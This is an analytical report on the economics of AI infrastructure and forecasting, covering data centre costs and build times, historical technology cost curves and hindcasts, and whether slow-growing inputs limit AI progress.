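Engineers describe a data centre's size by the power its servers can draw. Including cooling and other equipment, a site with one gigawatt of servers needs about 1.3 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run.

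Buildings last longer than servers, so a fair comparison needs yearly costs. Epoch AI multiplies each up-front cost by a capital recovery factor,

$$\frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

which is the yearly payment that repays one dollar, with interest at rate $r$, over a life of $n$ years. Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the building, and arrives at a total of $8.5 billion a year. Those figures imply roughly this split:

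| Part of the site | Up-front cost | Yearly cost | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $24 billion | $5.8 billion | 68% |
| Building, electrical equipment, cooling and land | $14 billion | $1.8 billion | 21% |
| Electricity, staff and other running costs | none | $0.9 billion | 11% |

The total annual cost depends heavily on how long the servers stay useful. It would be about $13 billion if they lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven. A 10% rise in the cost of the building adds only about 2% to the total.

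Data centres are getting more expensive to build. According to JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook*, the average cost worldwide rose from $7.7 million per megawatt in 2020 to $10.7 million in 2025, or 7% a year. American consumer prices rose by about a quarter over those years, so the increase after inflation was roughly 2% a year. AI sites cost more than the average, and CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* (2026) gives $14 million to $16 million per megawatt for the most demanding ones. In the United States and Canada, costs per megawatt have risen 21% since late 2024, according to a guide by the property company Cushman & Wakefield, summarised in IREI's *Data center construction costs rise 21% per-MW* (2026).

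ConstructConnect's *Data Center Construction Input Costs Rise Significantly* (2026) reports that the average American data centre project more than doubled in cost in a year, to $1 billion, while its floor area grew 9%. Materials explain some of the increase, since the price of steel rose 22.5% and that of copper wire 17.9%. But new buildings also fit more power and cooling into each square metre, so the cost per square metre exaggerates the rise in construction prices.

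Data centre construction costs about 2% more per megawatt each year after inflation, but each year's new chips do 29% to 40% more calculation per megawatt. The construction cost per calculation therefore falls by 21% to 27% a year.

### How long the largest sites take

Epoch AI tracks the largest data centres through satellite images and building permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power. The low end was a projection by Elon Musk's xAI for its Colossus 2 site in Tennessee. The dates are approximate. Epoch AI assumes that the first servers start running 150 days after the images show a finished roof, unless the cooling or power equipment is still missing.

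Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for server power at one site has doubled every ten months (growth of 2.3 times a year), and the record for computing capacity every seven months (3.3 times a year). The ratio of the second yearly rate to the first is 1.43, close to the yearly improvement in calculation per watt. Developers can set such records without building faster, because they build several similar halls at once and open them in stages.

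How long a data centre takes to build also depends on its location. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate the time from final approval to first operation at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. These figures include the wait for power but not early planning, and reaching full capacity takes about another year. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, switched on its first phase after 13 months. The company Colt opened a smaller site in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

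In one financial model of a 100-megawatt American data centre, a year's delay costs $543 million, or about 5.5% of the site's value, and doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million.

### Does the decline in construction productivity apply?

Goolsbee and Syverson (2022), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, found that inflation-adjusted value added per worker in American construction was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, a fall of about 1% a year. Labour productivity in manufacturing rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

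The decline in construction productivity depends on which price index is used. By official figures, construction prices rose 5.5% a year after 1970, compared with 3.4% for prices across the whole economy. If Goolsbee and Syverson adjust for inflation with the economy-wide index, construction productivity grows almost as fast as productivity in the rest of the economy. They therefore checked physical output in housing, which needs no price index, and found that housing productivity was stagnant at best. Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, does a simple version of the same check. Building 100 square feet of American house took about 85 hours of work in 1962 and takes about 86.5 today, although a modern house also has to meet stricter standards.

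Moving construction into factories has generally not helped. Potter says this is because plots and local rules differ, builders make too few copies of anything, and a factory-made house has to be taken apart for transport, survive the journey and be reassembled.

Data centres have some advantages over houses. A few large companies order the same power room again and again, and the equipment inside is valuable enough to justify a long truck journey. In Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, the research firm SemiAnalysis modelled a 50-megawatt hall built in the ordinary way and then from factory-made modules:

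| Measure | Built on site | Built from modules |
|---|---|---|
| Construction time | 18 to 24 months | 12 to 18 months |
| Electrical and mechanical work on site, per megawatt | 12,000 hours | 4,500 hours |
| Cost per megawatt, without servers | $14.6 million | $13.5 million |

Building with factory-made modules cuts work on site by 63% but cost by only 8%. Much of the work moves to the factory, switchgear and transformers cost the same wherever workers install them, and the module maker adds its own profit margin. The 8% saving happens only once, and costs rising 7% a year would cancel it in about 14 months.

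The time saved is more valuable, but it has limits too. Crews still have to prepare the ground and pour foundations, which takes about five months. At the end, engineers have to run all the systems together and simulate failures on site, because the grid supply and generators are there. Very wide loads need a bridge review of one to three weeks in each state they cross. Some operators also told Bontigui and colleagues that modules were unreliable, and repairs on site can take up all the time a module saved.

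Some developers simplify the building as well. Meta's first five permanent buildings at its site in New Albany, Ohio, took two to three years. It announced fabric-covered halls there in July 2025 and had eight standing by April 2026. The halls are less durable than permanent buildings, and they do not speed up work on power, cooling or testing.

The long decline in construction productivity is a poor forecast for data centres, whose builders have saved time. But they did so by moving work off site, and there is no evidence in the cost figures that data centres now get cheaper every year, as solar panels do.

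### Workers, permits and neighbours

The SemiAnalysis figures imply that fitting out one gigawatt in the ordinary way takes 12 million hours, or about 6,000 people working for a year. Using modules would cut the workforce on site to about 2,250 people. Arnold (2026), in *AI data center build advances at full speed*, counts more than 23 gigawatts under construction worldwide in September 2025.

Electricians do 30% to 40% of the work on a data centre, and they usually train for four or five years. SemiAnalysis expects a shortage of them in the United States from 2027, worst in states such as Texas and Ohio. The developer Crusoe raised wages by 30% to attract workers to Abilene, which needed more than 9,000 at its peak. Another developer, QTS, estimates that labour shortages have added 20% to 30% to construction costs per megawatt.

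Permits add another 12 to 13 months, which cannot overlap with construction in SemiAnalysis's timeline, so a modular site takes 24 to 30 months in all. Faster building makes permitting a larger share of the total. Bisnow's *With Speed At A Premium, Big Tech Data Centers Are Going Modular* lists growing community resistance among the causes of slower approvals.

By 2026 the opposition had reached national politics, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it is unlikely to take effect, but they say the public is genuinely worried about energy prices, the environment and jobs, and warn that lawsuits and local resistance can delay projects for years. In New Jersey, where the cloud company Nebius is building a campus, Governor Mikie Sherrill has presented a plan to regulate AI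 data centres as energy costs rise.

People in the industry worry less about permits than about power. About half of respondents to Foley's *2026 Data Center Development Report* (2026), a survey by an American law firm, named energy as the greatest obstacle. The survey found that permit problems may ease by 2030, while limits on water use are likely to get worse.

### From electric motors to AI

Users do not need new equipment to use a new model. The model runs in the data centre, and a phone or laptop only sends the request and displays the reply, so a developer can offer it to every customer on the day of its release. The widespread use of cars, by comparison, depended on building roads.

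People can have access to a technology long before they gain much from it. The economist Paul David described the best-known delay of this kind in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison's company opened its first American power station in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power used by factory machinery, and their share didn't pass half until around 1920.

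The old factories had a single steam engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved a little fuel. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then build on one storey, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the others. Most owners waited to make this change until their old buildings wore out, and managers and engineers had to learn the new layouts. Productivity growth in American manufacturing jumped in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to electric motors.

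An insurer that adopts AI without reorganising its work may gain little, like a factory owner who switched to electric motors but kept the old drive shafts. Suppose the insurer takes ten working days to settle a claim, and its staff spend one of them reading and writing. A model that does that part instantly would cut the time to nine days. Cutting it to three would require changing who approves payments, which records the model may open and who is responsible for its mistakes.

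By a simple count, AI is spreading much faster than electric motors did. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. The ratio of users to non-users grew by 60% to 70% a year, compared with about 15% a year for electric motors between 1899 and 1920. If AI use kept growing at its current pace, half of American firms would use it by about 2030.

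However, David's figure is a share of all the power that factories used, whereas the survey counts a firm as using AI even if only a few employees ask a chatbot for help. The share of work that firms have reorganised around AI is certainly lower than the share of firms that use it.

Spending is growing quickly too, but most of the available figures describe suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. Arnold reports that the 14 largest listed data centre operators will invest close to $750 billion this year, up from just under $450 billion. SemiAnalysis's rule of thumb is that a cloud company earns $12 million to $15 million a year from each megawatt of servers, well above Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million for the yearly cost. This revenue shows that customers expect AI to be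 worth the price, but some of them are AI companies spending investors' money, and others are still running trials. More than 60% of the people Foley surveyed expect a correction in the data centre market by 2030.

| Measure | Data centre | Use of AI by firms |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | megawatt of server capacity, without the servers | a firm that uses AI in its work |
| Yearly change in unit cost | about +2% after inflation (0.98 times as much per dollar) | price of a given test score −80% to −90% (5 to 10 times as much per dollar); cost of reorganising unknown |
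| Yearly growth in quantity | power of the largest site 2.3 times (+130%) | share of American firms about 1.6 times (+60%), 2023 to 2025 |
| Lead time | about two years in the United States, plus about a year for permits | days for access, probably years for reorganised work |
| Class | site-built, with a growing share of factory-made parts | software-like for access, closer to site-built for reorganised work |

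Reorganising a firm to use AI resembles a construction project, because each firm has its own records, rules and staff. But AI has two advantages over the electric motor. Firms do not have to wait for a building to wear out, and a software company that finds a better way to settle claims can sell it to every insurer. The gains from AI should therefore take less time to arrive than the four decades that electricity took, and should come soonest in jobs that are much the same from one firm to the next.

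## How well improvement curves have predicted

Researchers test improvement curves by hindcasting, which means making a forecast with only the data available at some past date and checking it against what happened. If a chemical's cost record runs from 1950 to 1970, an analyst can fit a trend to the costs from 1950 to 1955, forecast each year from 1956 to 1970, and measure the 15 errors. Moving the window forward by one year gives another 14 forecasts, and repeating this until the window ends in 1969 gives 120 forecasts from a single record.

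### Hindcasts of technology costs

Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. The formulas were Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year delay, Goddard's law (in which cost depends only on the current year's output), a combination of Wright's and Goddard's laws, and a combination of Wright's and Moore's laws.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short periods, which suggests that accumulated production matters as well as the size of today's factories. The combination of Wright's and Moore's laws matched past costs well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. When time and production rise together, a formula can attribute falling costs to them in almost any proportion and still fit the past. *The need for better statistical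 testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, by Baumgartner, Way and colleagues, identifies this problem, overfitting, as one of several unsound practices in energy forecasting. In Nagy and colleagues' comparison, errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

Farmer and Lafond tested only Moore's law, but they also asked whether a forecaster can know in advance how large the errors will be. They estimated each trend from the five most recent yearly changes and started each forecast from the latest cost. Their data allowed 8,212 forecasts, and they used the 6,391 that looked at most 20 years ahead.

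About a third of the 8,212 forecasts (2,701) come from one record, 79 years of American milk prices, because a long record allows more starting years and longer forecasts. Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis with equal weight for every technology and found no qualitative change. But forecasts from the same record also overlap heavily, so there are far fewer than 8,212 independent tests.

Lafond and colleagues then compared forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws for 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Even with this advantage, it did only slightly better, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. The two laws' forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

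### The technologies left out

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including crude oil, corn, gas power stations and nuclear electricity. They judged significance on the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. The 51 technologies that Lafond and colleagues studied come from the remaining 53, so the same filter applies to them.

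Suppose a technology gets cheaper for six years and then stalls for twelve. A forecaster in the sixth year would have predicted further progress and been wrong, but the technology might fail the significance test used to filter the sample, which would exclude those bad forecasts. The hindcasts therefore measure how well a trend predicts progress in technologies that did improve over the long run, not the chance that a technology with a few good years behind it will continue to improve.

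That chance matters for AI, where many cost records cover only a few years. The filter is less of a problem for Farmer and Lafond's work on the size of errors, because their error formula is the same whether a cost is falling, flat or rising.

### How the error grows

In their basic model, cost changes each year by a constant logarithmic rate plus a random shock. The standard deviation of the shocks is the technology's yearly volatility, $K$. An analyst estimates the rate from $m$ yearly changes and forecasts $t$ years ahead. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

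1. New shocks arrive in each of the $t$ years. If they are independent, their variances add up to $K^2 t$.
2. The estimated rate is an average of $m$ noisy changes, so it has a variance of $K^2/m$. The forecast applies the same mistaken rate for $t$ years, which multiplies the error by $t$ and its variance by $t^2$.

Adding the two gives

$$\text{variance of the forecast error} = K^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right)$$

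The two parts of the forecast error are equal when an analyst forecasts as many years ahead as the data go back. For shorter forecasts, most of the error comes from new shocks, which more past data cannot remove.

Volatility rises with the rate of improvement, and across the 53 technologies Farmer and Lafond fitted the line

$$K = 0.02 + 0.76 \times \text{improvement rate}$$

where the improvement rate is logarithmic. The line explains 87% of the variation in volatility.

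Together, the two formulas give a rough error band for any steady trend. Suppose an analyst uses ten years of data to forecast five years ahead, so that $t + t^2/m$ is 5 + 25/10, or 7.5. If the amount a dollar buys triples each year, the logarithmic rate is 1.10 and the volatility is 0.02 + 0.76 × 1.10, or about 0.855. The standard deviation of the forecast is 0.855 × √7.5, or 2.34, which corresponds to a factor of $e^{2.34}$, or about 10. The central forecast is a 243-fold improvement, and the one-sigma band, which should contain about two-thirds of outcomes, runs from 23-fold to about 2,500-fold. For a technology whose cost falls 23% a year, the same steps give a central forecast of 3.7-fold and a band from 2.0-fold to 6.7-fold.

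| Years ahead | Tripling each year: central forecast | One-sigma band, either way | Cost falling 23% a year: central forecast | One-sigma band, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 2.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 243 times | 10 times | 3.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 59,049 times | 46 times | 13.6 times | 2.7 times |

This is an illustration, not a forecast for any AI input. It extrapolates the volatility line slightly beyond its data, in which the fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, had a rate of 0.84. It also treats the starting trend as a clean yearly record, whereas estimates of the past rate of algorithmic progress differ.

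The wide band for the faster technology reflects uncertainty about how much it will improve, from 23-fold over five years (1.9 times a year) to 2,500-fold (4.8 times a year). Its volatility is high, but so is its rate, and on these formulas the chance of no improvement after five years is about 1% for both technologies.

More data would narrow the forecast band only a little. Even with unlimited past data, the five-year band for the faster technology would extend a factor of about 6.8 above and below the forecast.

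### Good years that follow good years

The basic model assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. In the hindcasts, squared errors were about twice as large as this assumption predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that unusually good years tend to follow each other, as do bad ones. Successive shocks therefore cancel out less often, which makes the forecast errors larger.

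They could match the size of the errors across all horizons by giving every technology the same autocorrelation parameter, 0.63. This widens the five-year band for the faster technology from a factor of about 10 either way to about 21, and the band for the slower one from 1.8 to 2.2. The right value is uncertain, because the technologies' own estimates averaged only 0.25 and each record is too short to measure it well.

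Farmer and Lafond also found that forecasts improved with longer windows of past data, up to 16 years, the longest they tested in detail. If rates of improvement often changed permanently, old data would mislead and short windows would do better. Analysts of AI rarely have 16 years of data. Epoch AI estimates that chips' calculation per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. With three years of data at that rate, the one-sigma band for a five-year forecast is a factor of 3.3 in either direction. With 18 years, it would be a factor of 2.3.

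Trends sometimes break. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of launching cargo into orbit, finds that the learning rate rose around 2010, so a forecast made then from the earlier record would have predicted too little progress. The study's central forecast uses the growth in cargo since the break, and has launch costs falling from about $3,800 per kilogram to $300 in 2040. It also tests growth rates from the past 10 and 30 years, because the choice of window is partly a matter of judgement. Farmer and Lafond's data include several such breaks, so the errors they measured already reflect their effect.

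### Two forecasts checked against later data

People who test forecasting methods on past data already know the outcome, which can influence the methods they choose to test. A forecast published in advance avoids this problem. Farmer and Lafond published one for solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. At their rate of 0.10 a year, the central forecast for 2023 is $0.30, with a one-sigma band, including autocorrelation, of about $0.15 to $0.62. Baumgärtner and Farmer give the actual 2023 cost as $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in 2013 dollars. Panels were therefore about a quarter cheaper than the central forecast and well inside the band.

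*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, describes a hindcast that fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors in computer processors from 1970 to 2014. All the actual counts from 2014 to 2018 fell inside its prediction intervals. Four years is an easy test after 44 years of data, and transistor counts don't measure what chips cost.

### Curves against experts

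The usual alternative to extrapolating a curve is to ask experts. Farmer and Lafond cite an extreme case where forecasts of American nuclear costs were about a factor of three too low for several decades. Many experts have a stake in the technology they are asked about, and they often share the same information.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues collected experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies and made their own with Moore's and Wright's laws, using data up to various past years. They checked both sets of forecasts against costs in 2019. The curves' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs more often. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the curves did. Those ranges may be too narrow, since actual costs had often fallen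 outside experts' earlier ranges.

Both methods underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies. Farmer and Lafond instead found that progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, though the bias was not significant up to 11 years ahead. The samples differ enough to explain the disagreement. Most of Farmer and Lafond's technologies are chemicals from before 1972, while Meng and colleagues studied energy during a period when solar and other technologies were improving quickly. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* (a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre), the team warned that its technologies are correlated and that it studied a particular period. Neither result justifies adjusting forecasts for AI up or down.

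Large energy models have predicted less accurately than improvement curves. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most such models have underestimated how fast renewable energy would spread and overestimated its cost. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy use and the climate and supply much of the evidence for United Nations climate reports. For solar, 85% of the scenarios had higher costs in 2040 than their central forecast. Several scenarios assumed that the world would have less solar capacity in 2040 than it has today.

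Most of that gap came from old data. Many scenarios started from a solar cost that was already too high, and most matched the curves after Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected it. The wind scenarios were close to the curves from the start. AI forecasts can contain the same mistake, since a starting figure for cost or compute can be out of date within a year.

Experts can still help when a technology has no record to extend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate a technology on Malhotra and Schmidt's grid of complexity and customisation, and analysts convert the ratings into a range of learning rates. In a check on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power (which focuses sunlight to make heat), the projected ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. This is encouraging, but hindsight may have influenced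 the ratings.

Way and colleagues used improvement curves to compare three futures for the world's energy system. They found that switching rapidly to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to rely on fossil fuels, even before counting climate damage. That saving depends partly on production driving costs down. Hindcasts can't establish that production has this effect, because Moore's and Wright's laws forecast almost equally well in ordinary times.

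### Time or production

Wartime orders depend little on cost, so they can help separate the effects of time and production. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American military production in the Second World War, which rose steeply and then fell. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of work per car kept falling more or less continuously. Factories were still gaining experience even though output was no longer rising.

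The three researchers assembled 152 monthly series on the labour needed to build ships, aircraft and vehicles, the unit costs of more than 500 military products, and price indices for army contracts. They estimated how much of the monthly fall in these measures came from cumulative production and how much from a steady time trend independent of output.

| Data | Average monthly logarithmic rate | Share from the time trend | Share from cumulative production |
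|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per ship, aircraft or vehicle | −0.066 | 33% | 67% |
| Unit cost of military products | −0.008 | 60% | 40% |
| Army contract prices | −0.008 | 54% | 46% |

In the labour data, cumulative production grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.201 a month and had an exponent of −0.217. Multiplying the two gives a monthly change of −0.044. Adding the time trend of −0.022 gives the −0.066 in the table.

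The even split is an average over products that behaved very differently. Clothing and other common goods rose in price during the war, and the researchers left them out of the main estimate for contracts. When they gave each category of contract its own time trend, the effect of production disappeared, although the data were too few to rule out the original estimate. They also had to guess how much of each product factories had made before the war. Under any plausible guess, the time trend accounted for at most about 70% of the fall.

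Even where production predicts improvement, some of that improvement may have another cause. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed rising productivity at the yards that built Liberty ships, standard wartime cargo vessels, to experience. Peter Thompson later collected better data on the yards' equipment and found that much of the gain came from investment in machinery. Another researcher found that productivity at Boeing's Seattle plant, which made the B-17 bomber, stopped growing when the plant cut output. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer did not find that pattern in their wider data. They had no monthly figures for research spending, which also grew very fast during the war.

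### Does Moore's law follow the calendar?

The same question applies to chips, but there has been no wartime experiment to help answer it. People who think Moore's law depends on time rather than production point out that many technologies improve before anyone makes them in quantity. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Christopher Magee and collaborators, who found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where the yearly number of patents, their measure of experience, did not grow exponentially. Chipmakers also benefit from advances in optics, chemistry and software that they did not pay for, and these advances would continue if chip sales levelled off.

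The argument that progress depends on investment starts from the fact that chip spending has never levelled off for long. While transistor costs fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.50 a year, cumulative production grew at 0.58, or 79% a year, and the research effort behind chips also kept growing. The steady fall in costs over those decades therefore fits a law based on cumulative investment as well as it fits one based on time.

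In a study of the chemical industry that Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe, costs followed production most closely for products whose manufacturing the company had tried to improve through specific research projects. Companies spend on such research when they expect to sell a lot, which suggests that expected sales can lower costs before the sales happen. If chips work the same way, companies might cut research as soon as they expect demand for AI to weaken, well before production slows.

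The wartime split is the best direct evidence on the question, but it comes from weapons with mostly fixed designs that factories made for a few years. Chip designers change the product every year or two. Neither time nor production alone is likely to explain all the improvement in chips, but nobody knows how much each contributes.

### If spending on AI slows

Moore's and Wright's laws would give different forecasts for AI chips if buyers stopped increasing their spending. Suppose chip output has doubled every year and the cost of a calculation has fallen by 33% a year, and output then stays flat for five years.

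Cumulative production used to double every year, so if the latest year's output is 100 units, earlier years add another 100 and the total is 200. If output then stays flat, the total rises to 300 after one year (up 50%), 400 after two (up 33%), and 700 after five, a 3.5-fold increase. The table compares three assumptions about what drives the cost down. The middle row assumes that half of the old rate of decline came from time and half from production, in line with the wartime results.

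| What drives cost down | Fall in cost, first flat year | Fall in cost, fifth flat year | Calculation per dollar after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only (Moore's law) | 33% | 33% | 7.3 times |
| Time and production equally | 27% | 22% | 3.9 times |
| Production only (Wright's law) | 21% | 8% | 2.1 times |

Under Wright's law, progress continues even when output is flat, because cumulative production keeps growing, but the predicted gain after five years is smaller than under Moore's law by a factor of 3.6. That difference is larger than the error band for chips, which is about a factor of 2.4 either way with ten years of data.

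The result also depends on what an analyst counts as production. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, found that forecasts with the same learning rate can differ materially depending on whether the analyst assumes that makers share experience across designs, regions and components. For AI chips, an analyst could count only Nvidia's chips, all AI chips, or every advanced chip, including those in phones. If experience with phone chips also lowers the cost of AI chips, a slump in AI spending would slow the fall in cost by less than the table suggests.

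Slower progress could also have caused slower production, rather than the reverse. If each new chip offered a smaller gain, buyers would have less reason to replace old ones, so production would slow. The data would then fit Wright's law even if production had no effect on cost.

Forecasts of AI compute usually multiply calculation per dollar by dollars spent, so they need a trend for spending as well as one for cost. Hindcasts have mostly tested cost trends. Farmer and Lafond did some exploratory work on production and found that it seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. By Epoch AI's figures, higher spending accounted for about 85% of the growth in AI compute sold in 2024, on a logarithmic scale. The good record of cost curves gives no reason to expect that growth in spending to continue.

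## Whether the slowest input sets the pace

Cost curves cover one input at a time. To forecast AI capabilities, an analyst also has to know how the inputs combine, because they grow at very different speeds. Algorithmic efficiency has risen several-fold a year, while ASML plans to make about 30% more lithography machines in 2027. According to the bottleneck argument, the slow input then sets the pace:

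1. AI progress needs several inputs and cannot do without any of them.
2. The inputs are complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.
3. At least one input grows slowly.
4. Progress therefore slows, sooner or later, to the rate of the slowest input.

The disagreement is mostly about whether the inputs are complements, which depends on the inputs in question. Chips and electricity are almost perfect complements, because neither is useful for computing without the other. The scarcest of chips, power and buildings therefore limits the supply of compute.

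Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Slow growth in training compute therefore lowers the growth rate of effective compute but does not cap it, unless better algorithms help only in larger training runs.

The main dispute is about AI research, which needs both thinking and experiments. AI systems may soon multiply the amount of thinking. If more thinking cannot make up for a shortage of experiments on scarce chips, algorithms would also start to improve at the pace of hardware.

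### How easily one input replaces another

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of one input falls by 1% relative to another, companies use about σ% more of it relative to the other. Suppose the price of chips halves relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, companies use about 1.4 times as many chips per worker, and their spending on chips falls relative to wages. If σ is 2, they use four times as many, and their spending on chips doubles relative to wages. Inputs are called complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

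The usual formula for output $Y$ from two inputs $X$ and $Z$ is

$$Y = \left(w\,X^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-w)\,Z^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on $X$. Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and over five years one grows 3 times a year and the other 1.3 times. The fast input reaches 243 and the slow one 3.71. At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponents become −1, so output is 1/(0.5/243 + 0.5/3.71), or 7.3.

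| Elasticity of substitution | Output after five years | Growth in year one | Growth in year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 3.7 times | 1.30 times (+30%) | 1.30 times (+30%) |
| 0.5 | 7.3 times | 1.81 times (+81%) | 1.33 times (+33%) |
| 1 | 30 times | 1.97 times (+97%) | 1.97 times (+97%) |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 123 times | 2.15 times (+115%) | 2.94 times (+194%) |

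The bottleneck argument is right only for the top two rows. At an elasticity of 0.5, output grows quickly at first, but by the fifth year its growth has slowed almost to the rate of the slow input. An unlimited supply of the fast input would raise output only from 7.3 to 7.4. At an elasticity of 1, growth never slows, and above 1 it approaches the rate of the fast input.

The ceiling depends on the weights. At an elasticity of 0.5, lowering the slow input's weight from 50% to 10% would raise the ceiling from 7.4 to 37.

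Models of AI progress often assume an elasticity instead of measuring it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, combines thinking with physical work and equipment at an elasticity of 1 and gives thinking a weight of 0.7 because wages make up about 70% of research spending. If AI multiplied the thinking by 1,000 and nothing else changed, research effort would rise 126-fold. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, it would rise 3.3-fold.

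### Weak links in the economy

Economists developed the bottleneck argument to explain growth in whole economies. In 1967 William Baumol observed that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services that improve slowly take up more of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this idea to AI and concluded that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their examples, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth stays steady, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income even though they do fewer and fewer tasks. They also found that the same logic can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

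Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links. They calculate how much the economy would gain if machines did some of its tasks with infinite productivity:

$$\text{gain} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of total spending that goes to those tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use in their simulations. If all work that people do at a computer became infinitely productive, which they put at a third of GDP, GDP would rise by about 19% at an elasticity of 0.3, 50% at 0.5 and 238% at 0.75.

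These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed, but in practice it grows, and a weak link stops limiting growth once a machine can do that task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, their total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would have grown 87% less between then and 2023.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth depends heavily on the speed of automation. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business, yearly growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken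 over, a step they call "heroic".

Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because its author thinks automation will come earlier. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation is fast enough. Both disagreements are about how soon the weak links disappear, and they do not require the links to be any less limiting while they last.

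### Can researchers replace experiments?

We can learn little about AI research from an elasticity for the whole economy. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) made a first estimate for leading AI companies. Wages at these companies rose while the price of a calculation fell, so the companies had a growing reason to use compute in place of people. The more easily compute and people substitute for each other, the more compute per employee should have risen. Whitfill and Wu tested this on 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

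One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. Whenever wages doubled relative to the price of compute, research compute per employee rose about sixfold.

However, researchers may need experiments close to the size of the newest models, not just more calculations. If a company has six times as much compute per researcher, but its largest model also takes six times as much to train, each researcher can run only as many full-size experiments as before. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of compute and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company also ran more large experiments.

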